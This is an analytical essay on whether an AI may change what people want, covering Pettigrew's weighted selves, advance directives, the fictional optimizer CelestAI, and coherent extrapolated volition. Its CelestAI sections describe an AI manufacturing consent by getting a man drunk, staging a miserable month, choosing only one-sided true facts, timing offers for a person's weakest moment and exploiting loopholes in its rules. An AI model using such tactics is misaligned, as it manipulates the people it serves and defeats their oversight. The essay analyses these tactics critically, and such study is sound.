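Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he explains that he developed the idea after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In his project summary for the University of Bristol, he compares combining the selves' values to combining climate scientists' judgments about future sea levels, and he uses the most popular method for doing that, a weighted average.

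Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. Her present and future selves score the two lives out of ten, and the future self in each column is the person she would become in that life.

| Self | Weight | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| Present | 0.3 | 7 | 4 |
| Future | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Weighted average | | 6.7 | 6.1 |

With these weights, she should remain childless. If she moves a tenth of the weight from her past self to her future self, the average becomes 6.5 for remaining childless and 6.8 for having the child, so she should have the child. Giving all the weight to the present self is the same as using the earlier standard, and giving it all to the future self is the same as using the later one. Pettigrew's method allows any weighting in between, so most of the disagreement becomes a dispute about the weights. The method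 also assumes that a point means the same to each self, which is no easier to establish than it was for Ada and Cleo.

The method limits what someone can gain by changing her. With the original weights, even a drug that made the future parent score her life at 10 would raise the average only to 6.6, still below 6.7. But that limit depends on how much weight the earlier selves have and on the scale stopping at 10. An optimizer using the weights in the second example could raise the average by making her want a child.

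Medical consent leaves the decision to the patient as she is when the doctor asks, provided she has capacity. She may care about her future satisfaction a great deal or not at all. The doctor doesn't have to average her present and future preferences, but he also can't overrule her on the grounds that she would be very satisfied after treatment.

### Binding a later self

People sometimes want their present preferences to decide their treatment even after those preferences change. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person states while she is well how doctors should treat her in a future crisis. Someone with bipolar disorder might ask them to admit her during her next manic episode even if she objects then. The Dutch patient did something similar when he agreed to be committed, since he might well have wanted to leave once he was manic.

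Such a directive usually takes effect only when the person loses capacity. Meier and D'Sa explain that an earlier decision, even a careful one, doesn't bind a patient who has capacity. This works fairly well for mania, but it doesn't protect a patient from a treatment that changes what she wants and leaves her reasoning intact. If the AI made Cleo love the sports hall, she would pass any test of capacity, and a letter she had written beforehand asking for the library would have no legal force.

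In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who tries to close this gap. He will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard him as someone else. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

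Many readers think the wife of Parfit's nobleman should keep her promise. As a young man, he wanted the peasants to have the land, and he didn't make that conditional on still wanting it later. Yet the older man is sane, and he may have learned something since. Suppose instead that the young nobleman had fiercely defended his class, made his wife promise never to let him give away any land, and grown more generous with age. Far fewer people would want her to hold him to it. Our sympathy for Parfit's young nobleman may come more from concern for the peasants than from a belief that younger selves have authority over older ones.

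His wife is also free to use her judgment, which matters if nobody can foresee how he will change. A fixed instruction telling an optimizer to preserve the young man's ideals would work equally well for the generous nobleman and the selfish one, and would prevent him from changing his mind for good reasons.

### The limits of a yes

Consent can make it permissible to change what someone wants if she knows roughly what will change and by how much, and agrees without pressure. The case is stronger if she can try the change and reverse it. Open-ended permission to improve her preferences doesn't meet these conditions, because she hasn't agreed to any particular change.

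Being able to reverse a change does little good if the changed person never wants to. The manic man could not competently decide to have his stimulation reduced, so renewing his consent would mean periodically returning him to the unstimulated state and asking again. Doctors would have to decide how often to do this, each time would leave him bedridden for a while, and he might object. Reversibility and renewed consent are even harder to rely on when the party asking is far more capable, such as CelestAI, a fictional optimizer that needs permission to change a mind.

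The Dutch patient's agreement gave his doctors a good reason to restore the stimulation, but it didn't show that he was better off on the ward than he would have been in the nursing home. If he had told a nurse a year later, while manic, that he had never been happier, she would still have had to decide how much weight to give his answer.

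## CelestAI, a fictional optimizer that needs permission to change a mind

Unlike the Dutch patient's doctors, who had little to gain from his answer, an optimizer that scores itself by the later standard has a lot to gain from the answers it gets. In 2012 a writer who uses the name Iceman published *Friendship is Optimal*, a story about CelestAI, an AI in this position. She may not alter anyone's mind without permission, but she is far cleverer than the people she asks, and nearly all of them eventually agree.

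### The rule and the ways around it

In TV Tropes' summary of *Friendship is Optimal*, the toy company Hasbro hires a studio called Hofvarpnir to make an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. The studio's head, Hanna, is a leading AI expert who had to shut down one of her earlier AIs when it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. She builds CelestAI, modeled on the cartoon's Princess Celestia, with the single goal of satisfying everyone's values "through friendship and ponies." Iceman writes "values" where an economist might write "preferences." CelestAI then finds a way to move people into the game permanently. The process destroys their bodies, and they live on as ponies in a simulated world called Equestria.

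Hanna could have chosen a much worse goal. Another programmer in the story accidentally builds an AI that would have released a plague to force every face into something like a smile if CelestAI hadn't stopped it. CelestAI aims at what people want rather than how they look, and she understands those wants extremely well.

Hanna also forbids CelestAI to coerce anyone into uploading, and requires her to get a person's spoken or written consent before uploading him or altering his mind. According to TV Tropes, he must also want the alteration at a fundamental level. These restrictions depend on how Hanna defined "consent" and "coercion," and her definitions leave gaps.

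CelestAI doesn't need informed consent. The right words count even if the speaker doesn't understand them or isn't thinking clearly. Lars, who works at Hofvarpnir, gets drunk on a single virtual beer at one of her centers, apparently because she has put a lot of alcohol into his bloodstream. She then talks him into uploading, though no hospital would accept consent it got by making a patient drunk.

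The definition of coercion that Hanna gave CelestAI doesn't include changing someone's circumstances until he chooses what CelestAI wants. Lars made a fortune from the game, but the money loses its value as people leave for Equestria, and he complains that he can no longer spend it on making himself happy. When he accuses CelestAI of coercing people, she says her methods don't meet Hanna's definition.

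She can tell Hofvarpnir's employees only what she believes to be true, but she decides which truths they hear and in what order. With David, a lonely student, she dwells on his failures with women and offers a theory about whom they prefer. The theory sways David, though Iceman leaves open whether it is right.

Lars's first month as a pony is miserable. He then learns that CelestAI could have altered him to enjoy it, and that he would have refused if she had offered at the start. He asks why she didn't arrange for him to want the alteration. She stares at him until he realizes that she did. He asks her to change him, and she does.

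By then Lars knew what he was asking for and really wanted it, so his request was much better consent than his drunken agreement to upload. But CelestAI had arranged the month that made him want it. She makes some other changes as part of the upload, without needing a separate request, so people can immediately move like ponies and are attracted to them.

### Who counts, and what a refusal protects

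The permission rule protects only humans, and CelestAI uses the definition of "human" that Hanna gave her. When she spreads into space, she finds an alien species that fits the definition, though most people wouldn't call it human, and she brings its members into Equestria. Other species don't fit the definition, so their preferences have no effect on her score, and she destroys them and turns their worlds into computing hardware.

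CelestAI also creates new people. Butterscotch, a pony David befriends in the game, becomes a person after he uploads. CelestAI removes parts of her history, including constant bullying. CelestAI could not ask her permission beforehand, because Butterscotch became a person only through these changes. If CelestAI counts Butterscotch's satisfaction too, she can raise the total by creating people who already love the lives she has planned for them, though Fehige would not count this as an improvement.

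The rule protects a human who refuses. The last man on Earth never agrees to upload, and CelestAI lets him live out his life. But he can't keep the world he wanted to live in by refusing. Many of those who leave had essential jobs they didn't enjoy, so their departures make life harder for everyone who stays.

Suppose a town has 100 people. One of them would leave if CelestAI spoke to him, another would leave once one neighbor had gone, a third once two had gone, and so on. CelestAI can empty the town by persuading only the first person, although the other 99 would have stayed if he had. Everyone who leaves consents, and CelestAI doesn't have to mislead anyone. Ada can refuse to let CelestAI change her mind and still find that everyone she wanted to play sports with has moved away.

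*MLP*, an essay about the cartoon and its fans, reports that readers were about evenly split between seeing the story as a utopia and seeing it as a horrifying dystopia. This is one fan's impression, not a survey, but the split makes sense because almost everyone in Equestria is very satisfied by the standards they hold after their minds are changed, while many would have been appalled by the standards they held before.

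### Whether Lars may stay as he is

In Equestria, Lars spends most of his time drinking and having sex, and wants to do nothing else. Readers argued online about whether an AI like CelestAI ought to help him become something more. One defended his right to stay as he is. Another thought a life spent satisfying instincts was barely human and that Lars could have a far better one.

The defender would let a persuader tell Lars facts he doesn't know, point out that two of his preferences conflict, or offer moral arguments he hasn't heard. But the defender would not let the persuader hum a tune that triggers a fault in Lars's brain and overwrites a preference. If an argument changes Lars's mind, the later Lars follows from the earlier one because he judged the argument by his own standards, whereas the tune would work whatever he thought of it.

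The defender admits that this distinction is moral rather than natural. Using the tune is wrong because people object to having their minds changed that way. A persuader couldn't get around the rule by removing the objection first, because removing it would itself break the rule. This closes the loophole in Parfit's global theory, which someone could exploit by giving Ada a drug that makes her glad to be an addict.

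If Lars's preferences fit together and he is content to have them, there may be no fact or argument that would change them, in which case the persuader has to stop. The defender thinks that nobody has a duty to keep improving, and that in a world without scarcity Lars's habits don't harm anyone else. The defender concedes that doctors sometimes break the rule when they treat mental illness, but thinks they have an excuse that CelestAI lacks, because they can't offer patients a world where it is perfectly safe to be ill.

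The reformer compares persuasion to a word ladder, a game in which each move changes one letter of a word. COLD becomes CORD, then CARD, WARD and WARM. Every move is legal, yet the last word shares no letters with the first. People's preferences always conflict somewhere, and a clever enough persuader can use each conflict to take the next step. If she can get any result this way, forbidding the tune only slows her down. Lars can't easily write a stricter rule, because he can't define "hacking" precisely enough, and a rule that kept his preferences consistent over many years might stop him from changing at all.

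In the village, the AI could reverse Cleo's preference using only true statements. She scores the library 8 points above the hall. Suppose she hasn't heard twenty relevant facts, ten of which would each move her one point toward the hall and ten of which would each move her one point toward the library. If the AI tells her all twenty, she still prefers the library by 8. If it tells her only the ten that favor the hall, she ends up preferring the hall by 2, with a good reason for each change.

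The defender could add that a persuader must not choose facts for their effect. One test is whether the persuader would have mentioned the same facts if they had pushed Cleo the other way. CelestAI would fail this test constantly. But the test is about the persuader's motives, which Lars can't check, and even an honest teacher has to leave most things out.

The reformer's claim that a persuader could reach any result is harder to believe. The reformer said that anyone who has ever fantasized about killing could, over time, come to enjoy murder. Nobody has tested this, and Iceman's story doesn't support it, since he decided how persuasive CelestAI would be. The reformer also thinks that people already have most preferences at some level, and that the right conditions would bring them out. The defender replies that this makes the word "preference" useless. Gandhi didn't want to murder anyone,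 even if some pill could have turned him into a murderer.

The case for helping Lars doesn't depend on the word ladder, though. His habits isolate him, and he can't miss a kind of life he has never tried. If a friend drank all day and told you he was content, you probably wouldn't just accept that. The reformer thinks some frustration might get Lars to examine what he wants, but doesn't want CelestAI to make him unhappy for its own sake.

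Unlike Elster's fox, Lars has nothing out of his reach. But CelestAI built his surroundings, where there are about a hundred mares for every stallion, and she has already altered him to enjoy being a pony. The defender who protects Lars as he is now is therefore partly protecting her work. That weakens the case for leaving him alone, although it doesn't show what he should become. If Lars would value company once he had some, the defender can let his friends keep inviting him out. If he wouldn't, only the reformer thinks his life is lacking.

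### Someone who welcomes the change

The defender doesn't object to changing someone who already approves. If Cleo wants CelestAI to alter her, and either can see that the result is better or prefers to trust a wiser mind about it, the defender thinks CelestAI should go ahead. Even the tune is acceptable then, because its only fault was that people object to it.

But everything then depends on Cleo's approval, which a persuader can work toward by permitted steps. Lars, for example, had come to welcome his alteration by the end of the month. The defender therefore has to ask how Cleo came to approve. If she has wanted to be more easygoing for years, and the AI didn't influence that wish, she has a good claim to the change. If she began to want it after the AI started planning her days, her approval is much weaker evidence.

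The reformer has a different problem with Cleo. If she would accept almost any change, her willingness doesn't show which one would be good for her, so the AI has to rely on its own idea of a better life. It might also refuse a change she wants. If she asked to stop caring about the village children, a change that would make her happy with either building, the reformer could well decide that this would make her a lesser person and leave her as she is.

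Ben has expressed no view about modification, and whether he would mind a change may depend on which preference it affects. Someone who likes carrots and dislikes bell peppers might not mind if a painless procedure swapped those tastes, but she would probably mind if it swapped her feelings about two acquaintances, one of whom she likes for his kindness. The table shows what each rule would let an AI do to the three villagers.

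| Rule | Ada, who refuses | Ben, who hasn't said | Cleo, who welcomes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelestAI's | Rearrange her life until she agrees | Get him to say the right words | Alter her immediately |
| The defender's | Offer facts and arguments, then stop | Find out what he thinks about it | Alter her if the wish is her own |
| The reformer's | Lead her toward a better life | Lead him toward a better life | Alter her only if it improves her |

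### Consent under a great difference in power

The AI researcher Ramana Kumar has raised the general question of how to respect the wishes of someone you have a great deal of control over. Parents of small children face it, as does anyone who looks after a confused relative or takes a drunk friend home. They usually can't solve it by giving up their control, since a father who let his toddler do as she liked near a busy road would be abandoning her rather than respecting her.

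One proposal is for the stronger party to build the best model it can of the weaker party and correct the model whenever the weaker party does something unexpected. An AI could then run its model of a person, give it as much intelligence and power as the AI has, and negotiate with it as an equal. Each side would explain what it wants, and the model could suggest ways for the AI to reach its goals with less loss to the person.

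CelestAI's complete knowledge of the minds in Equestria let her arrange a month that ended with Lars making the request she wanted. She also knew that he would have refused at the start. An accurate model of Lars protects him only if she treats a refusal she can predict as if he had actually refused.

The negotiation adds protection, because a Lars with CelestAI's intelligence would have seen through the beer and the bad month. But this smarter Lars might also have lost interest in drinking, and might agree to cure the real Lars of it. Making the model of Lars more intelligent could change its preferences, and the defender would then ask whether it still represents him.

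Some people are also very hard to model. Young children often have no settled wishes, and adults can have motives that nobody around them would guess. If an AI's model of a person is poor enough, it might be better to leave that person alone, but it isn't clear how poor the model would have to be.

Another, more modest suggestion is for the AI to weigh one person's good against the good of her neighborhood and of humanity. If she lost out, the AI would tell her whose good it had put first and why. This wouldn't make Ada and the AI equals, but she could at least dispute the decision.

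Even honest offers that people are free to refuse can be dangerous under these conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls options that people would take to their own harm "Devil's Offers." Suppose CelestAI offers Cleo a permanent change that she would refuse on 99 days out of 100 but accept on the one day when she is tired and lonely.

If CelestAI asks once, on a random day, Cleo has a 1 percent chance of accepting. If CelestAI asks every day for a year, and bad days come at random, the chance that Cleo accepts at least once is about 97 percent. If CelestAI can tell when a bad day has arrived, CelestAI only has to ask once. CelestAI can ask again after every refusal, but Cleo can't take back a yes. Anyone who can predict the answer to an offer this well can largely determine it by choosing when to ask.

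Cleo would be safer if a permanent change required her to agree on ten different days that she picked herself. This would protect her well against random bad days, but less well against CelestAI, who could make the whole month bad, as she did for Lars. Banning offers of permanent change would stop CelestAI, but it would also keep a smoker from getting rid of a craving she has hated for years.

### Changes that people make for themselves

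According to Nora Ammann, who has written about how AI could affect human values, an AI would also wrong people if it made no such offers and kept everyone's preferences as they were. She argues that some changes in values are legitimate because people bring them about through their own choices, as when someone takes a music class in the hope of coming to love opera. A society that stopped people from doing this would restrict their freedom, even if it satisfied every preference they already had. She also argues, adapting Mill, that because people have often been wrong about what is worthwhile, they should keep enough freedom to discover further mistakes.

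An AI could take away that freedom without forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's work on what happens when people express their values as scores. A school that measures learning by grade averages tends to pay less attention to curiosity, which the grades don't capture. After a while its teachers may not notice what they are missing. An AI would make this worse by pursuing the score more effectively. A person reading job applications might come across an unusual candidate and realize the firm had been looking for the wrong thing, but a program applying the firm's existing criteria would reject them.

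Ammann imagines a man called George who asks an AI assistant which hobby to take up. If the assistant considers only his current values, it will suggest something similar to what he already does. He will probably enjoy it, but he may never find out what else he could have come to love.

Equestria does this to everyone, because CelestAI designs each person's surroundings to suit him. *varieties of doom*, an essay on what might go wrong with advanced AI, notes that she also creates a social circle for each uploaded person. The essay brings up the story while discussing a worry about loneliness. If an AI became better company than any human, people might have no reason to put up with one another. CelestAI's invented friends keep Lars from being lonely, but they have little reason to take him to a concert he expects to hate. She alters people when that raises her score and otherwise surrounds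 them with what they already like.

An AI that tried to keep our deepest values fixed and let everything else change could preserve the wrong ones, because people are often confused about which of their values are deepest. If CelestAI had preserved what mattered most to Lars when he arrived, she might have preserved his interest in money. The argument for this approach is that our deepest values are, by definition, the ones we never want to lose. We may want our opinions about how to organize society to keep developing, but only because deeper values guide how they should develop.

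On Ammann's account, Cleo can change without handing the decision to the AI. She could spend a season playing indoor sports with friends and see whether she begins to want the hall. She could stop at any point, and she would learn the hall's drawbacks as well as its benefits. The AI could tell her that the club exists. If it rewrote her preferences overnight, even at her request, she would have no chance to change her mind halfway through.

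It is hard to tell whether a change is really someone's own. People who choose for themselves still choose from options that others give them, and CelestAI could easily arrange a season of sports in which everything went suspiciously well. Lars thought he was making his own decisions throughout his first month.

### How far present systems resemble CelestAI

*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the website that hosts the story, objects that among real AI systems, "Nothing looks like CelestAI!" CelestAI has a utility function, a formal version of an optimizer's goal. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early center of work on AI risk, often reasoned about systems of this kind. The post says that neither AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, nor GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, has a utility function in that sense. It adds that nobody gave these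 systems a goal like CelestAI's and then watched them conclude that they should keep making themselves smarter.

This is a good objection to parts of the story. The fate of the aliens depends on the exact wording of a definition of "human", and engineers don't write such a definition into a language model, so it is a poor guide to what such a model would do. The story also gives no reason to expect a chatbot to turn galaxies into computers. The post also denies that any of these systems are agents, which is less convincing now that companies sell language models that carry out long tasks on their own.

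The argument about Lars applies even to an AI without a utility function. Ten one-sided facts would have the same effect on Cleo whether the AI picked them to change her mind or because earlier users had liked hearing them. The word-ladder argument is somewhat weaker for such an AI, because it assumes a persuader who plans many steps toward a chosen result. But a chatbot could push its users in one direction without such a plan if its training rewarded whatever they approved of. Researchers have begun to measure how much real chatbots influence people.

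Current AI systems also differ from CelestAI in who enforces their rules. CelestAI interprets her own rules, so when Lars accuses her of coercion, he has nobody else to complain to. If a chatbot gave Cleo only the ten facts that favored the hall, someone at the company that runs it could read the conversation, notice the ten facts it left out, and retrain it.

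## Coherent extrapolated volition and whose wishes it counts

CelestAI acts on what people say when she asks them, so she gains by choosing when to ask. Eight years before Iceman's story, Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they understood more. This adds a third standard for judging an outcome. Unlike the earlier and later standards, which use preferences that someone has at some time, it uses preferences that an AI works out by modeling people's minds and that perhaps nobody will ever have.

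In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Yudkowsky calls this request Fred's decision, but says Fred's volition is for box B, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. He actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. When the AI models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition. The AI has used Fred's second-order preference not to hate, as well as facts he didn't know.

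Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this method to everyone. The AI estimates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together." Under the last condition, the AI must model how people influence one another, since nobody develops in isolation. The AI then acts only where the resulting wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example of people who would all want to survive but would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings.

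### Blocking an action and approving one

Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong with an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only that Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one but complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance because he would accept it as soon as someone told him about the diamond. A wish he would accept only after years of education is at a medium distance, and one he would find incomprehensible is at a long distance.

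All three weaken the case for an action more than the case against it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

He gives no formula, but the rule can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose 100 villagers share a water supply, and the AI could add a harmless compound to it that makes everyone enjoy early mornings. After extrapolation, ten villagers support this with a strength of 3 each, one opposes any tampering with her tastes with a strength of 18, and 89 don't care. Suppose also that these wishes are distant enough to reduce the weight of support by half but the weight of opposition by only a tenth.

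| Rule | Support | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the strengths | 30 | 18 | Add the compound |
| Discount support more heavily | 15 | 16.2 | Leave the water alone |

The objector wins, but she has no veto. If just three of the 89 would come to support the compound with a strength of 1, support would rise to 16.5 and the AI would go ahead. Her protection therefore depends on how the AI extrapolates people who don't care. It would also shrink if her objection were muddled. (The AI could avoid the whole dispute by giving the compound only to the ten who want it.)

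Yudkowsky changed his mind about this rule while writing the essay. He worried that if every change needed such broad agreement, people could never replace a bad starting procedure with a better one. In the final version, the rule is mostly something humanity might adopt through its extrapolated wishes, so the objector can't count on it from the start. The AI still stops or asks a programmer if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. As another safeguard, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge," who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it.

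### Why the proposal counts everyone alive

Yudkowsky thinks an AI's programmers have no better claim to shape the future than anyone else. To test this, he imagines that terrorists are building the AI and asks what advice he would want them to follow. He would tell them not to trust their present convictions and to extrapolate everyone's wishes as well as their own. They would want him to follow the same advice.

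Counting everyone's wishes might also prevent a fight over the AI. Suppose Alice and Bob each want the AI to follow their own extrapolated wishes. Arbital points out that Alice can't give Carol a good reason to favor Alice over Bob, unless Carol's wishes are closer to Alice's. Equal shares are an obvious compromise, particularly before anyone knows what the AI will conclude.

A commenter on the same page doubts that equal shares are the obvious choice. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, while a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived. Equal shares would also take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators who are best placed to start a fight. If keeping the peace were the only aim, these people would probably need more than an equal share, which would be hard to call fair.

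The proposal includes infants and isolated tribes, who can neither help nor obstruct the project. It leaves out the dead, although the living could decide to include them later. Yudkowsky thinks extrapolating humanity as a whole matters for infants, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and an AI that extrapolated only her mind might turn her into an extremely clever infant. He also argues that a collective process could decide to give everyone separate control of their own lives, whereas separate processes could never combine to correct a mistake in how they were set up.

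### People who would still be cruel

A collective process leaves a minority vulnerable to the majority. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20 percent of people would care about kindness after extrapolation. The other 80 percent might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. They might also exclude the kind minority from later decisions, or make sure that its members grew up selfish too. In the last case, the majority would be voting to change the minority's preferences without its consent.

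He nevertheless refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI. He expects that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and he thinks that programmers who fix the result in advance have taken over the world, however good their intentions. He would let the programmers switch the AI off but not steer it. Ada would therefore have a right to refuse modification only if extrapolated humanity chose to grant it, so she would have much weaker protection than a hospital gives her.

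Arbital adds a fallback in which the AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the people who built it, to get a single yes or no to the plan based on everyone's wishes. If the answer was no, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. It would then check the new plan against the builders' extrapolated wishes, and shut down if the answer was no again. This gives the builders a veto that nobody else has, but they can't use it to write the plan themselves.

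Cruel people can also gain from a rule that lets strong wishes outweigh weak ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "parliament" in which delegates for different moral views bargain. In his original version, if bargaining failed, a lottery would let one participant decide everything. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this lottery would give a cruel minority bargaining power. Suppose 1 percent of participants truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 percent, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do slightly better to let the cruel 1 percent use all the world's resources in exchange for a promise not to hurt anyone. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted this as a decisive reason not to start the bargaining from such a lottery.

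### Animals and digital minds

According to Arbital, a few vegans who cared a great deal about protecting animals would probably prevail over a majority who didn't, because most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with such a powerful AI. But the vegans would have to use some of their influence on protecting animals, since the animals would have none of their own.

Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition is a proposal to count the wishes of every being that can have experiences. It draws an analogy with an AI that extrapolates only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. Men might turn out to want what is good for women too, but nobody would accept that risk if the AI could count women's wishes directly. The risk is greater for animals, given how people treat them on factory farms. It is also greater for digital minds, conscious beings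 that exist as software, because an AI might create vast numbers of them in simulations without regard for their suffering.

Arbital replies that if people would care about animals on reflection, the AI will protect them anyway, and if people wouldn't, giving animals a share from the start might lock in a mistake. It adds that the animals' extrapolated wishes might be alarming. But Arbital concedes that the builders could use both arguments to exclude the rest of humanity, so it relies mainly on the claim that animals are not among those who have to agree to the project. Infants aren't either, but Arbital includes them, partly because it would be unkind to ignore them, and that reason seems to apply to pigs too.

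A better reason for hesitation is that we don't know what a pig would want if she understood artificial intelligence. By the time she could assess a plan for the world's future, she would have very little in common with the original pig. An AI could still consider the pig's interest in not suffering without counting her extrapolated wishes.

Some digital minds might reason as well as people do, so their wishes would be no harder to extrapolate than ours. But anyone who could copy those minds could create extra votes, as CelestAI creates satisfied ponies. Sentientist CEV is now one of the main alternatives to the human-only version, though its author grants that practical or political obstacles might make it the wrong one to attempt.

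### When Ben would care and Cleo would refuse

Suppose Ben doesn't know that the library would offer a course he needs for a job he already wants. If he knew, he would rate the library at 7 and the hall at 5, and the library would win 15 to 14. As in the diamond case, the AI has found out what an existing preference implies, and Ben would agree as soon as someone told him about the course.

Now suppose Ben would reach the same scores only after ten years of studying architecture, which would give him a passion for reading rooms. The library still wins by a point, but Ada loses because of a preference that no living person has. The imagined Ben is about as similar to the real Ben as any stranger who went to architecture school. It is hard to call acting on the imagined Ben's wishes respect for the real Ben, who finds architecture dull and may always find it dull.

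Yudkowsky says that in everyday life you shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where he would readily agree, and that you should accept his answer if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. People are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. But he thinks different precautions apply to a powerful AI, and he doesn't want it to argue with people, because they should work out their own philosophies. Telling Ben about the course seems better than arguing with him or extrapolating his wishes, because it leaves him free to form the preference himself or not.

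Extrapolation can protect Cleo, who would accept modification. If she would say yes on one lonely evening but no whenever she thought it over, the AI should treat the yes as a mistake, like Fred's request for box A. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely changed their own minds, we would see making a change we would predictably regret as the same kind of mistake. But the modification might remove the regret, so the AI has to work out what a well-informed Cleo would say before the change.

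The reverse can happen with Ada. She may refuse because she believes that modification makes people dull, and she might accept if she learned that it doesn't. The AI can tell her this. If she still refuses, a forecast that she would change her mind can't replace her consent, just as it couldn't replace a patient's. A predicted refusal can still be a good reason not to modify someone, which matches the rule about blocking and approving that Yudkowsky first proposed and then made optional.

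### Changing a model of someone

One objection to CEV is that extrapolation itself changes people's preferences without their consent. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who is curious about a mathematical puzzle. If an AI models the hunter-gatherer learning enough to share that curiosity, it has replaced his wishes with different ones. CelestAI, by contrast, must get people's consent before she changes their preferences.

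The natural reply is that the AI alters only a model of the hunter-gatherer, who still wants to be chief. This removes the most obvious wrong, provided the model isn't itself a person. Yudkowsky worries that an extremely detailed model might be one, so he would forbid the AI from running conscious simulations. This might make its predictions about individuals less accurate, but he thinks it could still predict fairly reliably what a whole population would agree on.

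The reply doesn't deal with what happens next. If the AI rewrites Cleo's mind and builds the hall, she will at least enjoy it. If the AI builds the hall without changing her, because a wiser Cleo would have wanted it, she lives beside a building she doesn't want, and the AI has overruled her in her own name. In an online exchange titled *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, one participant objects on these grounds to promoting people's extrapolated values when those conflict with their actual values. Another answers that people often can't tell what they want for its own sake, so someone has to untangle their values before anyone can satisfy them.

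Yudkowsky concedes part of the objection. He says that CEV has no moral authority, and that he would have no duty to change his opinion if CEV's result differed from it. He also expects CEV to choose a few background rules and provide emergency help, not manage the details of people's lives. An AI limited to preventing disasters would seldom overrule people on local matters such as a village hall.

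### One person with several ideal selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a deeper difficulty, that there may be no single wiser Cleo. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but regularly turns generous readers into egoists. Cleo's ideal self is selfish if her idealization includes reading it and generous otherwise. Even if every version of her reads every book, the order might matter, just as the people we happen to meet at twenty affect what we value at forty.

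More information doesn't obviously help, because both ideal selves may know all the facts. Cleo could use her present attitudes to choose the procedure, but these may conflict or be mistaken. She could instead choose the procedure her ideal self would approve, but that is circular, and a brainwashed person also approves of the process that brainwashed her.

Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version tells him that the best possible world consists of intricate patterns of light that aren't conscious, but it can't explain their value to him. He could create a world of happy puppies instead. He would have become this being if he had gone through the procedure, but he isn't sure that this is a reason to obey it.

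Yudkowsky's idea of spread partly addresses this, since he wants the AI to leave options open where a person's future is unpredictable. But the AI can't measure how much Cleo's possible selves disagree until someone decides which procedures count. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and he would be content with any result that gave people a good place to live. He would allow the programmers to try about three starting definitions.

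Writers also disagree about whether extrapolation brings people closer together. Yudkowsky expects it to, because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, and because mutual hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. *CEV*, an online discussion of coherence and extrapolation, includes the opposite prediction, that people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes, so making them more like the people they want to be would drive them apart. On this view, it would be safer to combine people's present wishes first and then extrapolate the result.

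Carlsmith still sees some use in idealization. Hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, and agreement among these versions can expose some errors. He suggests that a person treat her ideal selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each one. This works better for a person thinking about her own life than for an AI choosing on behalf of billions, because the AI has to decide for them which advisers to believe.

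Recent work has mostly kept the aim of looking past people's immediate wishes but has given up the single endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor and doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent result. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV has no standard beyond what people would want, so an AI following it would lie if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of kind lies. The paper proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes can't override, and would allow values to differ beyond that minimum. Arbital itself says that CEV is far too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI.

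### Letting second-order preferences decide

Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, proposes that an AI start from people as they are. It would collect the comparisons a person makes in ordinary situations, or would make in slightly different ones, such as wanting sushi if she had walked past the restaurant. It would ignore what she could come to want under drugs, brain surgery or extreme persuasion. It would normally also ignore what she would want under CEV's conditions, because they are so unusual. But if she now wishes that a wiser version of herself could guide her, the AI would count that wish.

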